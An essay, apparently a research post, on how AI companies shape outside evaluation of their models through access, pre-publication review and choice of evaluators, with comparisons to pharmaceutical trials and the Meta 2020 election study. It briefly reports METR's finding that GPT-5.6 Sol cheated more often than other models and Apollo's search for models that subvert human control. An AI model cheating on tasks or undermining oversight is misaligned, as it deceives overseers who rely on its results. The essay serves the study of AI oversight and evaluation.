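OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

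### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both sides' accounts.

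OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

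These accounts don't settle what happened. An employee who is authorised to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something the company had good reason to protect, and outsiders can't judge whether Korbak did without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, employees who read about the case may well become more cautious with METR. A contract that lets METR publish its findings wouldn't make up for what those employees no longer tell it.

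### Free access for academics

Most academics have no part in testing models before release. A few years ago, companies usually offered them a small amount of free use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, gave successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits. In a 2024 report, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued that outside researchers needed better access to closed models than companies were providing.

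In July 2026 OpenAI made a far larger offer. It promised free access to its best publicly available models for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives the terms:

- Applicants must work at a university or college that OpenAI has selected and that does a lot of research.
- They have to prove their affiliation and describe their active research and how they intend to use the models.
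- OpenAI approves the applications, and each successful applicant can invite up to four colleagues from the same institution.
- OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data by default.

The invited colleagues count towards the 100,000. If every successful applicant invited four, OpenAI would have to approve only 20,000 applications, and those applicants would choose the other 80,000 people.

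*OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, from Axios, reports that each participant gets a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription. At that price, access for all 100,000 would be worth $240 million, though providing it may cost OpenAI much less. OpenAI described the offer as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research.

OpenAI did not announce any right to review participants' papers or any requirement that they publish about its models. It wants feedback and plans to create opportunities for researchers to share and highlight their work with the models. It says its strategy is to let researchers choose their own questions rather than decide which problems deserve attention.

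The programme does little for people who study AI models themselves. Axios points out that many of them want a model's training data and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse. Researchers reply that the restriction makes results harder to reproduce and models harder to evaluate independently.

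Since Mozilla's report, access has improved a great deal for scientists who want to use AI and for a few evaluators such as METR, but much less for academics who want to examine how closed models work.

Fellowships are another route to co-authorship, usually for people early in their careers. When Anthropic launched its fellows programme in late 2024, it offered $2,100 a week plus research costs for work on AI safety. Anthropic selected the fellows, and its researchers supervised them with the aim of publishing papers. A fellow can therefore co-author a paper with employees of the company that paid the stipend.

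### Who paid for FrontierMath

Some companies also pay for the tests that outsiders use to compare models. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

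Epoch had not disclosed OpenAI's role to all the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors.

OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to most of the solutions. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on this material, and Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

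A reader who saw the 25% score without knowing about the funding would have had no reason to ask who owned the problems, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested several innocent explanations for the lower score, including that OpenAI had used more computing power and a different set of problems.

OpenAI still uses FrontierMath to promote its models. In its July 2026 offer to academics, it mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83% on the test's hardest tier.

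### Papers written with academics

In September 2025, OpenAI economists and Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*. Its lead author was Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist and a professor at Duke University. The team used automated tools to sort a large sample of users' messages by topic, so that no researcher had to read them, and found that more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

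Only OpenAI had these conversations, so any economist who wanted to study them, however independent, needed its cooperation. The byline doesn't show who proposed the collaboration, whether OpenAI paid Deming, or whether the company could have stopped publication.

In November 2025, OpenAI employees and outside scientists published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. The outside scientists, who included the mathematician and Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, described how GPT-5 had helped with their research. The paper included four new mathematical results that its human authors had checked.

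The authors also discussed where the model fell short. But they chose cases in which GPT-5 contributed something new, so the paper can't show how often it helps a typical scientist. To estimate that, researchers would have to pick projects before knowing whether the model would be useful, then report all of them.

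## How far does the comparison with drug companies hold for AI companies?

AI companies decide who can study their unreleased models and often review what those people write, much as drug companies did with trial results. The comparison is weakest for ghostwriting, because there is no public evidence that an AI company has written a paper and then found an outside academic to sign it.

In the table, "documented" means that contracts, company statements or outside reports show AI companies using the practice. "Plausible" means that they have the opportunity and a motive, but nobody has shown that they do. "Unsupported" means that no evidence has appeared.

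| Feature | Drug companies | AI companies | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the object studied | Held the data from their own trials | Run their best models on computers they control, and can change or withdraw them | Documented |
| Choice of researcher | Sorted doctors partly by how much they supported the drug | Pick most early testers, by skill and subject as far as anyone knows | Documented, but not choice by opinion |
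| Early results as a source of standing | Briefed chosen speakers before other doctors saw the results | Let chosen testers publish around the launch | Plausible |
| Review before publication | Commented on drafts and sometimes kept results out | Often review drafts, and under some contracts must approve them | Documented |
| Concealed authorship | Hired writers and recruited academics to sign | Usually name their own researchers as authors | Unsupported |
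| Payment | Paid for talks, advice and trials | Pay some testers and give away free use of models | Documented, but not its effect on findings |
| Obstacles to later checking | Rarely shared trial data | Rarely let others test private versions, but sell access to released ones | Documented for private versions |

How much an AI company controls the object of study depends on whether it has released the model. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) compares social media companies with other industries and argues that academics studying other industries can often generate their own data. A university can buy an approved drug and run its own trial, but it can't build its own Facebook. This comparison is a little generous to drug companies, since few academics can afford a large trial. Still, a released AI model is more like a drug in this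 respect, because anyone who pays can ask it new questions, while an unreleased model is more like Facebook's internal data.

An AI company can alter or retire a model that researchers have just tested, whereas a drug doesn't change after a study. Paroxetine tablets sold in 2001 contained the same active ingredient as the tablets in Study 329.

### The case for the comparison

Suppose two research groups want to measure how often a new AI model lies. One gets access six weeks before launch and publishes its results on launch day, when journalists are writing about the model and have few other outside results to quote. The other group can't start until that day. By the time it publishes, other researchers may already be citing the first group, which will also have a track record and a contact at the company when the next model is ready. Sidney Gilman had the same kind of head start when he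 explained the bapineuzumab results to an audience that had not seen them.

Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI. Measuring it would require comparing researchers who got early access with equally able ones who didn't, and that comparison is also missing for medical opinion leaders.

There is better evidence that evaluators worry about keeping their access. METR said so itself after investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The subject also came up in mid-2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A commenter on Cleo Nardo's post *Model access for third-parties* asked whether METR was barred from saying if it could use Anthropic's Claude Fable without the usual safeguards. Someone at METR replied that they could probably share some things but didn't remember the exact policy, and that METR would usually raise an access problem in its report on the model.

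Another commenter thought METR would have a good reason to keep any special access quiet, because other groups might badger the companies for the same access and outsiders relied entirely on the companies' goodwill. Someone else was baffled that safety researchers would make the companies' arguments for them. A further comment said that Apollo Research did not have access to a version of Fable without its strict safeguards on AI research, so at least one evaluator's position was public.

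A few forum comments can't show how evaluators in general behave. But the argument for keeping quiet is what you would expect from people who depend on a company's favour, and no company had to ask for it.

Social media researchers have already lost access in this way. According to *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*, Facebook removed the accounts of misinformation researchers who were collecting political advertisements in July 2021. Facebook's rules forbade their method, so the removal was not simply punishment for criticism, but it showed other researchers how much access they could lose.

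Industrial selection could also work through access instead of money. Suppose ten groups test models for hacking ability and ten others study how months of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely people. If companies give early access only to the first ten, those groups will probably publish more and train more students. Researchers would learn more about hacking than about loneliness, even if every paper were accurate. This would less clearly favour the companies, because a hacking test can reveal a danger that delays a launch. Nobody has checked whether researchers with early access use methods that make models look better.

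### The case against it, and its limits

AI companies' researchers usually sign their own papers. "How People Use ChatGPT" lists OpenAI economists as authors, so readers could allow for their interest. AI companies also have less reason to hide their involvement. A Merck employee's name could make doctors suspicious of a paper, but many of the best-known AI researchers work for AI companies, and their names add to a paper's standing.

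However, DesignWrite's articles also appeared to be the work of the people who signed them until lawsuits made the files public. No comparable collection of an AI company's publication plans and drafts seems to be public, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

Outsiders can also check a released model much faster than a drug. Epoch tested the public version of o3 four months after OpenAI announced the model's FrontierMath score, and got a much lower result. The findings of the government trial that exposed the dangers of the heart-rhythm drugs came out three years after flecainide went on sale.

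Outsiders can repeat an early tester's experiment only while the company makes the model available to them. Nardo wrote that in late June 2026 the public could not buy the most powerful models at any price. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalled that Fable had at first been available for only a day or so.

Safeguards can hinder research even when a model is on sale. A researcher at Forethought, which studies long-term strategy for AI, reported that Fable often blocked requests that involved only reviewing documents and thinking through ideas. An early tester whose version had no safeguards would have studied a model that later researchers couldn't buy.

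Invited evaluators have published findings unfavourable to the companies, such as METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested. This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't demand praise, but weaker evidence that the research as a whole is balanced. Industry-funded cardiologists helped to lead the trial that discredited the heart-rhythm drugs, but companies had by then spent years using their funding to favour the wrong measure.

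Security gives AI companies a better reason to keep their list of testers short than drug companies usually had. A stolen model that finds software flaws could help criminals attack hospitals or banks, while a leaked trial result mostly helps people trade shares. But security is no reason to pass over a group that often criticises the company if it would protect the model as well as the group chosen instead.

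### The Facebook election study

A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election falls somewhere between the drug and AI cases. The outside academics had far more control than most authors have in company-run drug trials, but they could not have done the study without the company.

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approached professors Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. According to Reissman in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended them. Stroud and Tucker invited fellow members of Social Science One, and nearly all of them accepted. Academics therefore chose the 17-person team, though from a group Meta already knew.

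The academics negotiated strong terms. The Center for Social Media and Politics, which Tucker co-directs, reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academics who led each paper had the final say on the text. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money for themselves, which Tucker told Fortune (2020) was "crucial to our independence".

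Refusing to work for Meta also limited the team's access to data. Academics often become temporary employees of a social media company to use its raw data. This team wouldn't, so Meta's researchers handled the data on individual users. The academics could inspect the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran it.

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. In one experiment, some users' Facebook feeds showed the newest posts first for three months, instead of using the platform's ranking algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources in those feeds rose by 68.8%, but the users' political attitudes did not change significantly.

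### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, did 41 interviews with team members and read drafts and governing documents. His 2023 commentary in *Science* described the research as rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that other projects should not copy it. He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

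Meta let the academics switch off existing features or ask people to deactivate their accounts, but would not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team wanted data on who followed whom but understood that it couldn't have them. After *Science* accepted its paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

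Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There was also an innocent reason for the order, since these experiments were the quickest to analyse. Whatever the motive, the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not the problem.

Meta encouraged that reading. Its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. According to Columbia Journalism Review, some of the academics disagreed strenuously with Clegg's account, as did Wagner and officials at *Science*. Wagner pointed out that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. The academics controlled their papers but not how Meta publicised them, although they persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

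### The researchers' reply

Tucker drew the opposite lesson from the project. He called the findings a "huge illustration of the value" of making companies' data available to outside researchers in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). Stroud hoped the collaboration would persuade more companies to share data. Wagner partly agrees, since he thinks the academics could not have run these experiments in 2020 without Meta. ICPSR announced in *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023) that the team had put study data in a University of Michigan archive for other researchers.

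The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. The academics were free to report what they found, and Wagner doesn't dispute this. He objects that Meta could decide whether to allow a study and what kinds of experiment it could include, which a contract guaranteeing publication can't change.

Others would also find it hard to refuse payment as these professors did. Wagner noted that the professors could draw on their universities for research assistants and even a public relations firm, which many researchers in other countries couldn't do. An AI evaluator that turns down company money likewise needs donors.

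### A change during the experiment

A later check revealed a problem that the project's safeguards had not dealt with. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election. Meta designed the changes to make untrustworthy news less visible and so limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes altered the ordinary feed while the academics were comparing it with the newest-first feed, and the paper on that experiment did not mention them.

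According to the paper, the ordinary feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. This is the same difference as the 68.8% increase, but calculated relative to the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues found in separate Facebook data that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around that time.

If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, the ordinary feed would usually contain roughly 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the newest-first feed, not 41% fewer. For every 100 such posts in the newest-first feed, the ordinary feed contained about 59, and in that case it would have contained about 78 without the changes.

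That calculation probably isn't exact. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, their dates didn't match perfectly, and election misinformation may have surged at the same time. The original paper also warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, so their work doesn't show that the finding about political attitudes was wrong.

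They could check this only because Meta had shared another dataset with researchers, which it had not updated since 2022. AI evaluators face a similar risk when they test a model on the company's own computers. Even if they analyse their results correctly, they may not know that the company has changed the model or its safeguards.

### The access gap

Nardo's LessWrong post is mainly about outsiders who would use AI models to speed up their own research, whereas most evaluators want access so that they can study a model. These outsiders include evaluators, academics, forecasters and grant-makers, but not the general public. Nardo calls the difference between what AI companies' employees and these outsiders can use the "model access gap".

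The argument depends on how fast AI improves. Nardo guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. When progress is slow, an older model is nearly as good. If progress keeps accelerating, the same delay costs more each year. To illustrate this, *Model access for third-parties* uses forecasts from the AI Futures model of how much AI could speed up software research:

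| Date | With the best internal model | With a model three months older | With a model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times as fast | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In June 2028, an employee would work about 1.4 times as fast as an outsider whose model was three months older. Eight months later, the employee would be about nine times as fast. Nardo therefore thinks closing the gap might be worth more than hiring ten times as many people at outside organisations.

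These are forecasts, and the two older-model figures for 2028 have question marks in the post. Nardo also expects the table to exaggerate the gap, because outsiders do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software work. If progress doesn't accelerate in this way, a three-month delay will remain a minor nuisance.

An evaluator with much weaker models than the company it is checking might be unable to keep up with the company's work. METR's investigators, for example, needed AI to read the records of the Hugging Face break-in. Drug companies could withhold trial data from their critics, but they had no comparable power over the statistical tools those critics used.

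### Objections to closing the gap

Security is an obvious objection to giving outsiders access, since every extra user could leak a model's secrets or misuse it. Letting outsiders retrain the model for their own purposes adds to the risk. A commenter who agreed with Nardo replied that the total risk need not rise much if there were only one outside user for every five employees with access. That seems reasonable if the outsiders protect their accounts as well as the company does, but a small research group may find that expensive.

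Others doubted that companies would hold back their best models for long, because companies need the revenue. Nardo had suggested that the models of mid-2026 might be the last generation that almost anyone could buy, but in the comments he put the chance at only about 10%. Companies released stronger models to the public later that year. Because they need revenue, companies will probably release their models eventually, but they could still delay by several months.

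Equal access to a finished model would also leave out much of what evaluators need. The commenter who agreed with Nardo pointed out that the ability to retrain models and examine their internal workings matters much more to people who study AI than to those who use it to speed up their work. Nardo thought safeguards weren't yet hindering external safety research, but a commenter replied that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a "huge issue" for their group's work on controlling AI.

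The history of opinion leaders suggests another objection, that somebody has to choose which outsiders get access. Nardo wants access for people "trying to make the future go well", and companies and their critics will disagree about who fits that description. If the companies choose, giving access to a selected few could make those few more dependent on them. Daniel Carlat could give up Wyeth's $500 lunchtime talks and still practise psychiatry, but a research group that had built all its work around a company's private model would find it much harder to give up its access.

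## Which rules would protect researchers who are given early access?

The best protection for researchers with early access would be a right to publish after at most a brief delay by the company, along with a public account of what the company let them see. The EU's code of practice for AI companies includes parts of this, but its strongest protections start only once a model is on sale.

No single rule covers everything. For example, giving researchers six weeks with a model instead of one week would make a test more thorough, but it wouldn't help a researcher whose contract lets the company block the paper.

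### What researchers need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published research and interviews with AI researchers to describe how they used models and what they lacked. Many tests of what a model can do required only sending it questions. Research into how a model works internally required far more access, often including the ability to change the model's inner calculations and see the effect.

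Access considerably influenced what researchers chose to study, and they dropped some projects because they couldn't get a suitable model. This somewhat supports the idea that access, like money, can cause industrial selection, though interviews can't measure how large the effect is.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a service that would let researchers train a model further, compare related models, and keep using an old version after a newer one comes out. Keeping old versions available would let other people repeat an early tester's work. Companies would offer the service at least to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects", so somebody would have to decide which researchers and projects qualified.

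### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a company can give an evaluator: use of the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Business days |
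|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of its training, and brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 |
| 2 | Train it on the evaluator's own data and see the probability of each possible next word | A detailed description of how the company tested it | At least 20 |
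| 3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 |

More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for less of another. An evaluator with only a week can't do much with a large file of background information, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find by asking questions, however much the evaluator knows about the training data.

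Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to rely on existing tests and may find only the obvious problems.

Charnock and colleagues admit that deeper access carries security risks. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to get round them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. Someone who sees the model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally carry one company's secrets to another. The company's staff must also set up and supervise the access, perhaps while busy with a launch.

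They think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own computers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and making them sign confidentiality agreements. They consider level 2 clearly achievable for companies. They may be right about security, but a confidentiality agreement can also stop an evaluator from publishing. The levels describe only what an evaluator can see. They don't cover what the evaluator can say about it or who chose the evaluator.

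Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's code, which they call open to interpretation. The lowest standard, "best practice", depends on what AI companies already accept as good practice, so the minimum could stay low if every company offered little. Time is an exception because the code itself specifies 20 business days, far more than evaluators usually got.

### What the EU and US texts require

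The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate these models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

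Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement of the Act's rules for these models would begin on 2 August 2026.

In the US, the most detailed plans for outside evaluators are still proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would require each leading developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. Anthropic says this would go further than existing law in California and New York.

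Under another US framework, a government body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore protect the public very little.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, with continuing access like that of employees. They would test finished models, examine how the company trains them, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two limits on the pace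 of development.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank doesn't pick its supervisors, whereas Anthropic picked METR.

### A right to publish

A guaranteed right to publish would stop a company from suppressing a report it dislikes. Anthropic's June proposal includes publication by the evaluator, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also argues for public reporting. METR already has much of this freedom at Anthropic, and on 5 November 2026 it published two reports on the company.

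METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto over the review might have been tempted to block it.

A right to publish may make companies more careful about what they show evaluators. Companies can also refuse access altogether, so the right works best where a law or a binding promise requires them to grant access.

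### Limits on what a company can remove

The other report shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

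But in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, since Amodei thinks AI is advancing too fast, but any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors. Readers can't tell how much each reason mattered.

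A rule that limits review to "security and confidential matters" would have allowed all of this. A stricter rule would have to define which commercial secrets justify a redaction and require the company to give a reason for each redaction. An independent reviewer could then compare the full and redacted versions. However, the reviewer would also learn the secrets, and there would probably be some disputes about what counts as one.

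Settling confidentiality before writing the public report may also help. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it first wrote each a private report, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. A company that has already cleared a fact for release will find it harder to call it confidential when it dislikes the conclusion, though the private report may have shown the company what METR was likely to conclude.

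Companies can also do damage by being slow. For evaluators who study a model after release, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to have a public procedure for reporting flaws. Under that procedure, the company normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, but it can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would seriously increase the danger.

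If the same limit of thirty business days applied to early access, a tester who sent in a report on launch day might have to stay silent for the six weeks when interest in the model was highest. A shorter limit seems practical for most reports, because the four companies in METR's assessment had only a week to comment on the draft, though fixing a security flaw can take longer.

### Choosing the researchers

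Published criteria would make it harder for a company to pass over critics without explanation. The EU's code requires companies to publish criteria for choosing the evaluators who get free access after release. Anthropic has voluntarily published its own, which emphasise expertise and independence.

A company can easily publish its criteria for early access, but many people meet a standard such as "expertise", and the company still chooses among them. Outsiders would learn more if it also published how many groups applied and why it rejected some of them. Rejected groups might not want to be named, so the company may have to publish only totals.

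Researchers would have less reason to please the company if someone else chose which of them got early access. The EU's Digital Services Act already sets up a similar system for data from the largest social media platforms. A national regulator decides which researchers qualify, and applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds their work.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because AI has only about five leading developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. But the government would need far more staff, and it might have its own reasons to avoid embarrassing a national champion or to exclude its critics. A regulator that chose from a pool of qualified private groups would need fewer people, but it would still have to check that each group could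 keep a dangerous model secure.

### Protection from retaliation

Good-faith testing can look like an attack. Someone who checks whether a model will help write a virus has to ask it to, which probably breaks the terms of use. The company might then close the account or sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, in which AI companies would promise not to punish such research.

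Companies that sign the EU's code agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats.

This would give companies less control, because they would have to investigate before closing a suspicious account, and criminals may claim to be researchers. The code reduces the problem by protecting only evaluators the company has already accepted, but that leaves out people who find a flaw without an invitation.

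The promise is in the code's section on monitoring after release, so it doesn't clearly help someone testing an unreleased model. It also wouldn't make a company invite a critical tester back. A company that never sues anyone can still give early access to a different group next time, and the first group could hardly prove that its criticism was the reason. A promise of access to several models in a row would protect the group better, but it would also leave the company stuck for longer with an evaluator who turned out to be careless or incompetent.

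Employees who help evaluators need separate protection. A safe harbor for METR would not have protected Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

### A standard disclosure statement

A standard statement in every paper would tell readers what access the researchers had, who paid and what the company could change. The two reports METR published in November open with nearly the same statement on redactions. METR explains that it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

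Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI, where six of its staff are spending four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". The right proved useful within three weeks, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Apollo later reports that it found nothing, readers will know to ask how much it could examine.

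Writing such a statement takes an hour or two. Getting permission is harder, since the terms themselves were confidential under one of OpenAI's published contract excerpts.

The invented group had six weeks' early access to Larch 4, a new model from a company called Larch, to measure how often the model lies. The group's statement might look like this:

> Larch invited us without advertising the opportunity, and we do not know whom else it asked. One of us gave a paid talk at Larch last year. We used Larch 4 for 30 business days before launch, including a version without safeguards, and could read its reasoning. We could not retrain it or examine its internal workings. Larch described its own tests for lying but did not show us the data. Larch paid us no fee for this work, but it gave us free use worth $40,000, of which we spent $9,000 on other projects. We planned 14 tests before we had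 access, ran all of them and wrote the paper ourselves. We changed two tests after a Larch engineer pointed out a fault in them. Larch had ten business days to review the paper and remove security-sensitive or confidential material, but it could not block publication. It removed two descriptions of safeguards and the result of one test. Our main conclusion does not depend on that result. We made no other changes at Larch's request. Other researchers can check our work on the launch version, which Larch has promised to keep available for a year, but they cannot use the version without safeguards.

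From this, a reader can tell that the paper reports 13 of the 14 results, that other researchers can repeat the work on only one of the two versions of the model, and that $9,000 of the free use subsidized the group's other research.

Readers would still have to decide how much the money matters, and evaluators disagree about this. METR refuses fees from the companies it evaluates. Apollo normally asks for a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators deserve to be paid. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates.

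The group can't tell readers why Larch chose it, whether Larch turned down a more critical group, or whether other testers wrote reports that never came out, because only Larch knows. Larch could publish a list of everyone who had early access, with a link to each report or a note that there wasn't one.

Larch 4 may also have changed during the 30 days, as Facebook's feed did during the 2020 election study, and the group might not know. Larch could sign a dated record of every change to the model and its safeguards, but outsiders would have to trust the record unless an evaluator inside the company had checked it.

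The statement may not be true, since reports of drug trials have sometimes left company funding out of such declarations. The group may also have softened a sentence, perhaps without noticing, because it hoped to test Larch 5.
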